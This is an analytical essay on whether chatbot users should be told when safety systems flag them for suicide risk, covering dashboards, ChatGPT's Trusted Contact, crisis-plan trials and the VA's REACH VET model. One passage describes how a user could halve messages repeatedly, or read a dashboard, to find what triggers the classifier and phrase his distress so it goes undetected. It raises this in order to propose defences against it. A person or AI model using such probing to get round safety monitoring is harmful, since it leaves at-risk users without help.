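American veterans are a useful comparison because they can read all their mental health notes. *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes* explains that clinicians in the veterans' health system can't withhold selected ones. Monaci, Javaher and Barello (2025), in *Open Notes in Mental Health*, reviewed 22 studies, including a survey of 178 veterans who had read their notes. Most said the notes helped them understand and take part in their care, while a minority felt worried or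 judged. In interviews with 28 veterans, trust often rose when the notes seemed honest and matched what the clinician had said in person, and fell when they contained mistakes or judgmental wording.

Other results are mostly favourable, though they vary a lot. An earlier review, *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records*, includes a study in which 108 of 115 participants thought that reading therapy notes online was a good idea. In one study, 49% of 178 people felt more in control of their care, compared with 82% of 52 people in another. Serious distress seems to be uncommon among patients in general. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites an American survey of more than 22,000 people, not limited to mental health, in which 3% to 5% were very confused or more anxious after reading their notes.

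These findings suggest that most people would tolerate a dashboard, but they probably make it look better than it would be. The patients chose to open their records, and anyone who dreaded them could stay away. Most had also met the clinician who wrote the notes and could ask what a sentence meant. A ChatGPT user might come across an entry she didn't know existed, written by software about a conversation she thought was private. Most of the studies in Monaci and colleagues' review come from rich countries, and many rely on one-off surveys, which can't show what the same people would have felt without access.

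### Correcting an entry, and rereading it later

Most people who see a mistake don't try to correct it. In the Norwegian survey, 55% of the mental health patients who found a mistake or omission did nothing about it. A quarter raised it at their next visit, and 12% phoned. One patient had found a note claiming that they had been suicidal for years, "which is not true at all", and complained that getting a record corrected was far too difficult.

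A comment box would be easier to use than a hospital's complaints procedure, but users would still have to find it. If a tenth of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people in the earlier hypothetical example opened the dashboard, and the same share of them acted as in Norway, about 450 people would object, or under 5% of those wrongly flagged. Their objections could still help everyone else if the provider used them to find out what its classifier gets wrong.

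People also find more mistakes when they can see more detail. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* compares Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and probably includes many of the same Norwegian respondents. More than twice as many people found errors in Sweden, where patients can read an extensive record, as in Estonia, where they get only a summary of their care. A dashboard that showed only a date and a category would give users little to object to, even if the full safety summary were badly wrong.

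A provider might be tempted to keep its safety summaries hidden. According to Monaci and colleagues, clinicians often softened their wording once patients could read it, and some wrote less candidly. Wang and colleagues mention Norwegian professionals who kept separate "shadow records". A company could similarly show the user a gentle entry and give the model a blunter summary. The user's corrections would then have no effect on the answers she gets. If the two versions have to differ, the dashboard should at least include every factual claim that the model will rely on.

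Rereading an entry after recovery raises a different problem. The Norwegian survey covered whether people had ever felt offended, but not how they felt on finding an old entry once they were well. Some might be proud of how far they had come. Others might open the settings to change the language and see "self-harm topics" above a date they have tried to forget.

ChatGPT's ordinary memory already bothers some users by raising stale personal information. Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes how Brian Del Rosario mentioned his divorce while planning summer travel. For months afterwards, ChatGPT kept bringing unrelated conversations back to his marriage. A safety summary retained after the danger had passed could similarly lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question about sleeping pills as alarming.

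An expiry date solves much of this if it runs from the original conversation. Some Norwegian patients found that staff had copied an old diagnosis into newer notes. Similarly, if a new safety summary could draw on an old one and reset the expiry date, a record of one bad night might stay on a user's account for years. An email like the one OpenAI sends about age would also stay in the user's inbox long after the provider had deleted the entry. Deleting the entry removes evidence for a user who wants to complain about a mistake, so she should be able to download it first.

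### The three users and the dashboard

Safety summaries may be the best chance of noticing a user who writes obliquely, because he can ask about the dog in one chat and the bank account in another. If a dashboard displayed the summaries, he could see whether the system had connected the two. A blank dashboard would show him that his wording had avoided detection, and if he could delete a summary, he could break the connection himself. A provider could reduce this risk by letting users comment on a summary but not remove it from what the model can read before it expires. It could also wait a day before displaying a new entry. Repeatedly halving a message to find what triggers an entry would then take him four days, whereas the same test took four quick rounds when he could ask which model had replied.

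The novelist has the most to gain from the dashboard. It shows her that the scene in chapter nine set off a filter, that ChatGPT may be more cautious until a certain date, and that nobody has been contacted. She can also add a comment about her book. Without the dashboard, she might turn off memory or open a temporary chat to get a fresh start, not knowing that ChatGPT may still be using safety-relevant context from her earlier chats.

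The age line is harmless to the user with the shared device, because her controlling partner learns nothing from finding "18 or older" in her settings. But he could use an entry dated 12 October about self-harm topics against her. It would look like an official finding by a large company, and he could photograph it before it expired. The careful wording would protect her very little, since he could leave it out when he described the entry to a relative or a court.

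The dashboard could also undo precautions she already takes. If she asks about her insomnia in a temporary chat, her partner can't find the conversation in her history. OpenAI may hold a copy, but he can't open it from her phone. A dashboard entry about that chat would leave the trace she had avoided. The same would happen if she deleted an ordinary chat and the entry remained. An email would be worse, because it could appear on her lock screen while he was holding the phone.

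He could even create the evidence himself by typing a few desperate messages on her phone and waiting for the entry to appear. The system would correctly record that a filter had reacted to her account, but it could not identify who had typed the messages.

Monaci and colleagues note a related weakness in patient portals, where other people can get into health records through shared logins. In a Norwegian survey, 11% of mental health patients used the portal to share documents with relatives, compared with 16% of other patients. The mental health patients may have been more careful about who saw their records, but they were also much younger, and the survey didn't ask whether anyone had read a record without permission.

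As with fuller answers in the chat, a password would do little to protect her from this partner, who could order her to open the page. ChatGPT already lets people lock individual chats. But if she chose to lock her safety record, he could infer that there was something in it, so any lock would have to be the same on every account.

A safer version would show entries only when the user asked for them and would never email them. The user could immediately remove an entry from the display, and the page would then look as if the entry had never existed. To be accurate, the page would need a notice, shown to every user, that the list might be incomplete. That would make it less useful to the novelist, who wants a complete list, and it still wouldn't help if the partner looked before the user had removed the entry.

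The company could answer her most urgent question on a public page, identical for everyone, by explaining when it contacts other people and how it chooses them. Reading the page would leave a line in her browser history, but not a dated record about her state of mind. She couldn't learn from it whether the company had already contacted someone. To find that out, she would have to open something her partner could open too.

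## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: consent given before a crisis

Since May 2026, Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature, has let adults name one person for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Users choose the contact in their account settings, which don't show whether OpenAI has flagged them. Those who enrol agree to the alert in advance, and ChatGPT tells them about the flag before OpenAI tells anyone outside the company.

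### From nomination to alert

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) presented the feature as an extension of the alerts that parents can receive about a linked teenager's account. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, those alerts began in September 2025, after a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself.

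A user who wants to nominate his sister as his trusted contact opens the settings, enters her name and email address, and ticks a consent box. She must be an adult, and she has a week to accept an invitation that explains the role. If she doesn't accept, the feature stays off and he can ask someone else. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises him to talk to her first, and suggests telling her that a message from ChatGPT would mean he could use a check-in.

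Some months later, automated monitoring flags that he may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, his sister gets a short alert that includes none of the chat.

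Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reported that the alert first tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time". The contact has to open the details to learn that the user discussed suicide, so a colleague who glances at the contact's phone probably won't find out. The details also include a warning that the system may have misread the conversation.

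OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask the user plainly whether they are thinking about suicide. If the contact can't reach the user, they can try someone else the user trusts, and if they think the user is in immediate danger, they should call the emergency services. The user nominated one person, but a relative or an ambulance crew may also find out. OpenAI can keep its message short, but it can't control what the contact does next, and the user should understand that before consenting.

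The feature seems to have changed little since its launch. OpenAI's help pages now list WhatsApp among the ways to send an alert. They also describe the trigger as talk of suicide, while the launch post referred to self-harm. The change may reflect a narrower rule or just different wording.

### What the user hears, and what he doesn't

The most useful promise is in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, which says that ChatGPT will tell the user it may notify the contact if the system flags a conversation for human review. If the user gets no such message, staff won't review the conversation and the contact won't hear anything. An enrolled user can therefore learn something definite from silence, which wasn't true of Claude's banner or ChatGPT's routing. A classifier may still have fired, though, because a less serious flag could change ChatGPT's answers without a message.

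The warning comes close to explicit notice. The user learns what may happen and who may be told, and the reason is obvious because the feature has only one purpose. The warning may be less of a shock than an unexpected message, because the user asked for the arrangement. OpenAI hasn't published anything on whether users feel that way.

Woebot asked teenagers to confirm a crisis before it alerted staff. ChatGPT relies on the consent users gave at enrolment, and OpenAI's pages don't describe any way for them to correct a mistake, such as a song lyric read as a sign of crisis, before the reviewers decide. The pages also don't describe a follow-up message with the outcome, so someone flagged by mistake could be left not knowing whether their trusted contact will be alerted.

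He could phone her, as ChatGPT already encourages him to do. But a reply box and a message about the outcome would be easy to add. A message saying "we decided not to contact anyone" would need a reminder that the reviewers can be wrong and that a helpline is open, as would a truthful "no" to someone who asks whether he was flagged.

### Adults who don't enrol

The launch changed almost nothing for adults without a trusted contact. ChatGPT still offers helplines, and OpenAI may still write a safety summary about earlier conversations. The promise to warn users before human review applies only to Trusted Contact, so it doesn't entitle other users to be told when they are flagged.

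OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up Trusted Contact when a user seems to have suicidal thoughts and significant distress, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). A user who gets that suggestion can guess why, much as a user who sees Claude's banner can. But the suggestion comes when the user already seems to be in distress, and the contact may take days to accept, so the suggestion can't lead to an alert that night unless the contact accepts right away.

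People can also take precautions without naming a contact. One is the safety plan that Anthropic links to from its help page, although Anthropic doesn't describe any connection between the plan and its classifier. Another would be a content setting. An adult recovering from self-harm might want ChatGPT to leave out graphic descriptions of it, even if she asks for them on a bad day. OpenAI's Trusted Contact pages don't offer adults such a setting, and they refer people under 18 to parental controls. If a provider built one, choosing it wouldn't label a user as at risk, provided that people could also choose it simply because they dislike gore.

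### Choosing in advance how to be told

Trusted Contact lets users decide who else will hear about a flag, but they have no say in how they hear about it themselves. A fuller mode, which is hypothetical, could let them decide both:

| Choice made in advance | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| When to tell me | After every flag; only if the flag changes my service; only before you contact someone |
| What to say | "A filter reacted to this conversation"; an offer of help; a phrase I wrote myself |
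| Where to say it | In the chat; on a page I have to open |
| Whom else to tell | Nobody; one person I name |
| When changes take effect | At once; after a day |

The phrase is the most promising of these. A user could choose "Time to ring Dad", which would mean a great deal to her but little to someone reading over her shoulder. She would also not have to read a company's description of her state of mind.

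Some users might want to waive the warning before an alert because they know they would spend the hour persuading their contact not to worry. OpenAI doesn't offer this option. A provider that did would have to make sure users understood that they might first learn they had been flagged when their contact phoned them.

Choosing well is hard because most people have never read a notice that software has flagged them as possibly suicidal. A provider could show users a sample of each message before they decide. Users who chose to hear about every flag would also learn the most about what triggers the classifier.

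A bigger limitation is that most users would probably never open this page, so the provider would still have to decide what to tell them by default.

### Binding one's later self

One argument for enrolling early is precommitment, which means limiting now what one can do later. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. A woman who has been suicidal before may likewise know that she won't tell anyone on a bad night, so she might enroll a contact beforehand.

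Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes that will probably ignore a suggestion to call her brother, but if she chose him as her Trusted Contact when she was well, ChatGPT may still alert him.

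The obvious objection to the Ulysses comparison is that he couldn't untie himself, while she can remove her brother in the settings whenever she likes or take the conversation to another chatbot. She would be most tempted to remove him after the warning, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so would stop an alert that staff are already reviewing.

If she removes her brother, ChatGPT sends him a brief message saying that he is no longer her trusted contact. If he gets it at two in the morning, he may well call her to ask why. This is a weak safeguard, since it works only if he is awake and thinks the message is odd.

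A better reply is that the consent doesn't need to be binding. If the aim is informed consent, it is valuable partly because she can withdraw it. OpenAI would alert her brother because she asked it to and hasn't changed her mind, which is a far better reason than a classifier's prediction of what is good for her.

That reply seems right, but it means her earlier consent can't bind her as Ulysses's orders bound him. If she withdraws it on her worst night, her brother gets no alert, and a defender of informed consent has to accept that. For her consent to be informed, she should also know that strangers may read the conversation, that the alert may be wrong and that her brother may call an ambulance. And if she "hasn't changed her mind", she may only have forgotten a box she ticked two years ago, so a yearly reminder would help.

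As a compromise, a provider could let her choose at enrolment to have a one-day delay before she can remove her brother as her contact. This would suit her well unless he became violent and she needed to remove him immediately. If the provider added an emergency override for that situation, she could also use it during a crisis.

### What trials of crisis plans found

Psychiatric services have used arrangements of this kind for years. *Preventing compulsory admission to psychiatric inpatient care* describes crisis cards, which patients in some places carry and which can name people they trust and treatments that have helped before. Other patients draw up fuller plans with staff. Researchers have tested these plans in randomised trials, mostly to see whether they reduce compulsory hospital admission.

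The English version is the joint crisis plan. *CRIMSON* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010), the protocol for the largest of the trials covered here, describes how it works. A facilitator introduces the patient to a list of possible topics. At least a week later, the patient meets a psychiatrist and the member of staff who coordinates their care, and can bring a friend. The finished plan lists early warning signs, treatment preferences and who will hold a copy.

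These plans bind staff only loosely. English law requires clinicians to respect a patient's advance refusal of treatment, but an involuntary treatment order can override it. The trials therefore test something fairly close to the informed-consent version of Trusted Contact, in which people state their wishes without binding anyone.

In an earlier, smaller English trial, 10 of 80 patients with a joint crisis plan were treated compulsorily over 15 months, compared with 21 of 80 without one (risk ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.95). CRIMSON then tried to confirm this result with 569 patients from 64 teams, all with a history of relapsing psychotic illness. Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013), in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*, reported 49 compulsory admissions in the plan group and 56 in the control group. The odds ratio was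 0.90 (0.59 to 1.38), so almost none of the earlier benefit remained.

Two further trials used other kinds of plan. In *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 212 Dutch outpatients to make a plan with a patient advocate, make one with their clinician, or continue their usual care. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) enrolled 394 French patients to test plans written with the help of peer workers, who have experienced mental illness themselves. The table combines the two Dutch plan groups.

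| Trial | Follow-up | Compulsorily admitted or treated, with a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early English trial | 15 months | 13% | 26% |
| CRIMSON | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Dutch trial, emergency admissions | 18 months | 14% | 19% |
| Dutch trial, court-ordered admissions | 18 months | 13% | 26% |
| French trial | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

Every row favours the plans, but the differences in CRIMSON and in Dutch emergency admissions were small enough to be chance. The Dutch trial found a clear effect only on court-ordered admissions, which mostly follow self-neglect or social breakdown. Emergency admissions respond to acute danger, including suicidal behaviour, so the Dutch results are harder to apply to a suicide alert. With about 70 patients in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on emergency admissions.

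*Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder* (Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled five trials and found 25% fewer compulsory admissions with a crisis plan. *Crisis planning* (2021), a summary by the Australian research institute NeuRA, rated this evidence as moderate to high quality, but described the effect as small and reported no fall in voluntary admissions. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* cites a review that pooled six trials of shared decision-making, with crisis plans as one example, and found only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions.

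CRIMSON and the pooled figure conflict less than they seem to. Cutting CRIMSON's 20% by a quarter would give 15%, which corresponds to this odds ratio:

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.20/0.80}\approx 0.71$$

That is inside CRIMSON's confidence interval. Halving the rate would give about 0.44, well outside it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving, so it is good evidence against an effect as large as the early trial's, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

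Another explanation, offered in *Advance decision-making in mental health*, is that CRIMSON's clinicians took the plans less seriously. Most teams in the early trial knew the facilitator, a senior nurse, whereas CRIMSON's teams did not know theirs. The paper also describes CRIMSON's facilitators as less senior, although Barrett and colleagues call them senior nurses too. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but so is luck, since small trials often produce large effects that later shrink.

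The French results suggest that writing the plan may matter more than the document itself. The group offered help had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission than the control group, but staff followed only 17 more plans there, so following the plans can't easily account for the whole difference. Talking to a peer worker may have helped by itself, and Tinland and colleagues found slightly fewer symptoms and a greater sense of empowerment in the group offered help. However, everyone knew who was in which group, which could have influenced how patients answered and perhaps how staff treated them. The share of patients admitted at all was 36% with the offer of help and 40% without, so the main change may have been that more people went in voluntarily.

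An older trial suggests the same. Its patients wrote down their wishes without their outpatient team, and the plans had no significant effect. Ruchlewska, Mulder and colleagues (2009) suggested in *The effects of crisis plans for patients with psychotic and bipolar disorders* that the outpatient staff may not have known the booklets existed. Trusted Contact avoids that problem because the contact has to accept the role. But OpenAI only recommends that the user and the contact talk beforehand, and that conversation could be the most useful part.

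All of this evidence is indirect. The patients had serious illnesses that their services already knew about, and the trials counted compulsory admissions, not suicides or suicide attempts. Trusted Contact also stores just one person's name, without the warning signs or preferences in a crisis plan. OpenAI hasn't published a trial of whether its alerts help.

### Who enrols

Raila told NPR that OpenAI had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporting in September suggests that many people don't know the feature exists. The reporter and her editor both used ChatGPT and had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague then created a new account, and the app didn't mention it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. That may be because the feature doesn't work in voice mode yet. OpenAI says it is working on that.

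Enrolment may matter more than reviewer accuracy. The earlier hypothetical example had 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. If a tenth of each group had enrolled, and reviewers sent an alert for 80% of the real cases and 5% of the others, there would be 72 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Perfect reviewers would add only 18 correct alerts. Raising enrolment to half with the original reviewers would add 288, along with about 200 more false ones. Trusted Contact presumably uses a stricter threshold than the classifier in this example, so the real numbers would be smaller, but it still couldn't send alerts about people who never enrolled.

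Help with signing up seems to make a large difference. In the French trial, 55% of the patients offered a peer worker completed a plan, compared with 7% of the control group, who were told about the plans and were free to write one. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* reports that in CRIMSON, where a facilitator arranged the meetings, 221 of the 285 patients in the plan group finished the process. These patients had already agreed to take part in a trial. Of the 537 Dutch patients whom Ruchlewska and colleagues selected, 28% refused and the researchers couldn't contact another 32%.

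OpenAI's current approach is closer to what the French control group got, and arguably weaker, since many users don't hear about the idea. OpenAI can't switch the feature on by default, because the user has to name a contact and the contact has to agree. But it could ask every adult at sign-up to name someone or press "not now". Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before an emergency would be ideal.

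Asking everyone would also reduce stigma. An invitation to be somebody's trusted contact now reveals something about the sender, because the recipient may wonder what prompted it. If most people named a contact when they opened an account, as they do when registering with a doctor, the invitation would reveal very little.

The people most likely to enrol may be those who already talk to others about their suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose non-profit runs peer support groups, held focus groups with members who use chatbots. They wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly, but they already knew that talking to someone could help. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT and hid the worst of her distress from her family and therapist, might never have chosen a contact.

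Others have nobody safe to nominate, perhaps because they have lost touch with their family or are afraid of the only adult close to them. OpenAI recommends someone the user knows well, such as a relative or close friend, and allows one contact per account. A provider could ask helplines or peer-support charities to make the call instead, but they would need staff to do it and might not want hundreds of mistaken alerts. The French trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, made peer workers available to help patients choose a healthcare agent to hold their wishes. Lockman thinks ChatGPT can't replace a trained professional in working out who the right person is.

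### The three users and Trusted Contact

The user who only hints at his distress might enrol in Trusted Contact during a better month, and it is his best chance of having a person step in. A reviewer who saw his mentions of the dog and the bank account together might understand at once, but will see them only if the monitoring flags the conversation, which it may not. If it does, the warning gives him up to an hour or so before anyone checks on him. He could use that time to call his friend, as ChatGPT suggests, or to text the friend that any message from OpenAI is a mistake.

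Human review helps the novelist, because a person can usually recognise chapter nine as fiction. But each time the system sends a scene for review, she gets a warning and a stranger reads her draft. She could tell her sister what the book is about before enrolling, but then her sister might dismiss a real alert. Since she isn't in danger, she loses little by not enrolling.

OpenAI's rule lets the user with the shared device find out who might be told about her, which no other design could do. Under Trusted Contact, OpenAI alerts nobody about her unless she has nominated them and they have accepted, and it would warn her first. She can read this on a public page without enrolling. The rule covers only Trusted Contact alerts, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI would ever call the emergency services.

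If she nominates a friend, her partner can find the friend's name in the settings. He could also ask ChatGPT, since OpenAI invites users to ask it about the status of their trusted contact. He would learn far more from a warning about a possible alert than from Claude's banner.

He knows her passcode, so he could also enrol himself by entering his own email address, ticking the consent box for her and accepting the invitation on his own phone. OpenAI would then send alerts about her to the person she most needs to keep them from. If she found his name in the settings and removed it, ChatGPT would notify him.

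## Veterans and online screening: what being told of a risk result does to people

OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how its Trusted Contact warning affects users, but health services have been flagging people for suicide risk for longer. The largest example is REACH VET, a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) programme that has used a statistical model since 2017 to find the patients at highest risk. It seems to have done some good, but clinicians may have told very few of those patients that they had been flagged.

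### How REACH VET selects patients

Each month, software calculates a risk score from the medical records of everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years. It flags the top 0.1% at each facility, which came to about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Because VA flags a fixed share of patients, it knows roughly how many flags to expect. A chatbot's classifier uses a fixed threshold, so the number of flags depends on what people write.

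A REACH VET flag also differs from a crisis flag in that it is a forecast based on medical history, and the patient may feel fine that day. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) counted 84 deaths by suicide within six months among 30,288 flagged patients, or 0.28%. It is therefore accurate to tell these patients that they belong to a group with a raised risk, but telling them that they are going to kill themselves would be false for nearly all of them.

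The model misses 98.1% of the patients who die by suicide, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*. This is largely because it selects only one patient in a thousand.

The original model used 61 variables, and some would be awkward to explain to a patient. A clinician who gave a veteran the model's real reasons might have had to include his race. The weights in the Veterans Health Administration's (2017) training slides added 0.58 to a patient's score for being white and 0.56 for a suicide attempt in the previous 18 months, with extra points if the attempt was more recent.

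According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that VA's model gave extra weight to divorced or widowed men but to no group of women. The model also did not include military sexual trauma or violence by a partner. VA began using a revised version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The new version includes both kinds of violence and leaves out race and ethnicity.

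Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model uses 650 predictors and identifies cases better. With that many predictors, it may be impossible to explain both briefly and completely why the model flagged a particular veteran. *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026) reports that VA still listed REACH VET in the inventory of AI uses it released in January 2026. The outcome evaluations below cover only the original model.

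### What clinicians learn and what they pass on

A coordinator at each facility sees the flagged patients on a dashboard and notifies a clinician who works with them. The clinician reviews the patient's treatment, considers additions such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, and contacts the patient. Clinicians often learn something new from the flag, since Veterans Health Administration figures from 2017 show that staff had already identified only 30% of the top tier as high risk from signs and symptoms.

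The same training slides advised clinicians to present flagged veterans as "patients with complex care needs who may benefit from enhanced care". This is close to the design of Claude's banner. VA later recommended that clinicians tell patients about the model's result unless there was a clinical reason not to. Its script for the call lists suicide as one of several raised risks, along with hospital stays and death from illness.

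Many clinicians seem not to have told patients anyway. At one VA facility early in the programme, clinicians considered extra prevention services for each of more than 300 flagged patients, but only 7% told the patient about the high statistical risk. They may have worried about how patients would react, not known how to tell them, or thought that a phone call and a better treatment plan were enough.

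### What the programme achieved

Patients often enter the top tier after a bad few months, so many would improve even if VA did nothing. McCarthy and colleagues allowed for this by comparing four groups totaling 173,313 people. Two groups were the top 0.1% and the next 0.2% from 2017–2018, when REACH VET was running. The other two were patients the model would have placed in the same tiers in 2014–2015. For each group, they compared the six months before patients entered the tier with the six months after.

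| Change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before REACH VET | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Suicide attempts in the top tier fell by 7 percentage points before the programme existed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put REACH VET's effect at a 10-point fall, but comparing all four groups reduces the estimate to 2 points.

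After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated a fall of 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Adjusting for these two characteristics more than doubled the result, which is odd, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. The method also assumes that the gap between the tiers would have stayed the same without REACH VET, but the trends before patients entered the tiers weren't perfectly parallel. However, clinicians who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

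The programme was also associated with about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients. Among patients without a recent safety plan, the share who got one rose by about eight percentage points.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) found no clear effect on deaths in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, which followed patients for up to two years and included 266,246 observations. The hazard ratio for suicide, which compares death rates and would be below 1 if the programme helped, was 1.25 at one year (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at two years (0.68 to 1.24). These intervals are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or some harm. The researchers estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk over a year.

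### Extra care or being told

McCarthy and colleagues couldn't test the parts of the programme separately, so their results don't isolate the effect of being told about the flag. They also counted every flagged patient, including those clinicians never reached, who couldn't have learned about the flag from the call. In December 2018, clinicians reached 4,020 of the 6,624 patients flagged that month (61%).

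A rough calculation suggests that being told explains little of the benefit. If only 7% of patients heard about their risk, as at the facility above, and this alone caused the 2-point fall in attempts, the effect on the patients who were told would have to be:

$$\frac{2\text{ points}}{0.07}\approx 29\text{ points}$$

A sentence in a phone call would have to keep 29 of every 100 patients from a documented attempt within six months, which isn't credible. The adjusted 5-point estimate would require an even larger effect. Disclosure may have been more common elsewhere, but it would have to be far more common to change the conclusion.

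REACH VET is therefore mostly evidence about flagging people and improving their care, often without telling them about the flag. If anything, it supports silence combined with good follow-up. But it can't show that silence was better than telling patients, because VA didn't randomly assign which patients were told.

### What patients say they would want

Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients in three American health systems about models like VA's. Forty-two patients reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were unsupportive. Fifty of the 62 found it acceptable for health services to contact patients at risk.

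Thirteen of the 62 people said, without being asked, that contact might cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared that a flag could lead to coercive treatment or legal trouble, and some of them had been through involuntary hospitalisation or a police visit to their home. Only one person raised both worries, so 25 of the 62 had at least one. Most of the 62 still supported the models overall.

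Patients strongly preferred to hear about their risk from a therapist or counsellor they already knew. A minority would accept it from a family doctor they had a strong relationship with. The clinician's training mattered most to patients, because some had met clinicians who didn't know how to talk about suicide. Many thought a face-to-face conversation would reveal more, while some preferred an email because it was private and gave them time to think.

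Two of the three health systems were already trying out a model, but their clinicians deliberately didn't mention it to patients. One system prompted clinicians to ask about suicide at an appointment, and the other had case managers phone patients. Few patients reported anxiety about these conversations, and none reported damage to the relationship. But like most of REACH VET's patients, they had usually been asked about suicide without learning that software had picked them out, so the interviews don't give chatbot providers the evidence they need about telling people.

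Yarborough and colleagues also summarise a survey of 1,357 members of a large health system. Members supported the idea in principle but worried about privacy, stigma and strain on their relationship with their clinician. They wanted only trusted clinicians to see the result.

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward, who compared three versions of the phone call. One was VA's own script. Another described the result as a screening and warned that it didn't apply to the vast majority of people flagged. The third listed the patient's own risk factors and asked what they thought would help.

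| Version of the call | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| VA's script | 29% |
| Warning that the result is usually wrong | 28% |
| Patient's own risk factors and ideas | 42% |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Veterans did understand the programme better from the version that listed their own risk factors than from the one that explained error rates. This is a little awkward for chatbot providers, because the most honest thing they could add to a notice is that the filter is usually wrong. Some veterans liked the error-rate version because it was less alarming.

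Of the veterans asked how they would feel after the conversation, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless, 14% were neutral and 8% agreed. Those figures are reassuring but probably too optimistic, because each veteran answered about the version they liked best. They were also imagining the call, and nearly half of the patients given the questionnaire didn't return it.

### People who get a result from a website

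Online mental health screening is closer to a chatbot in one respect, since a website can give someone a worrying result with no clinician involved. Jacobson and colleagues (2022) studied the internet searches of a large group of Americans to see how such tools affected help-seeking and suicidal thoughts and intent. Kaveladze and colleagues cite this research when they argue that a cold referral to services the user wasn't looking for could do more harm than good.

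Search records can help spot a possible problem, but they are weak evidence for that causal claim. In a cohort study, researchers follow people without randomly assigning what each person gets, so those who are already worse off may visit different websites from other people.

Suppose that 15% of severely distressed people later search for suicide methods, compared with 1% of everyone else, whichever screening tool they use. One tool gives only a score, and 100 of its 1,000 users are severely distressed. Another adds a referral to a therapist, and 250 of its 1,000 users are severely distressed. About 24 users of the first tool and 45 users of the second will then search for methods. The referral would appear to have nearly doubled the risk, although it had no effect.

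Researchers can adjust for what people searched for earlier, but searches are a poor measure of distress and an uncertain measure of the outcome. Someone who looks up therapists may never book one, and a novelist may look up suicide methods for a scene. Even a real effect could come from the referral, the wording or the score. A website would have to vary these at random to separate their effects.

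Other research on online screening has similar gaps. *Do Online Mental Health Services Improve Help-Seeking for Young People?*, a 2014 review, includes a study in which 75.4% of students said that online screening had strengthened their decision to see a professional, but the study did not record whether they went. The review also includes two randomised trials, one of email-style information cards about depression and one of an online self-help programme. Both found no effect on help-seeking, but neither tested the effect of receiving a screening result.

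Choi, Milne and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Mental Health Screening on Promoting Immediate Online Help-Seeking*, randomised the feedback people got, comparing results based on norms with humorous ones, and counted clicks on a link to outside help. This design can show which wording gets more clicks, but not whether people are better off with no result.

### Testing the stigma argument

The stigma argument against explicit notice has three premises: the notice applies a discrediting label, the person accepts the label or other people learn of it, and this harms the person. If any of these is false, the notice doesn't cause harm through stigma, though it might still upset someone for other reasons.

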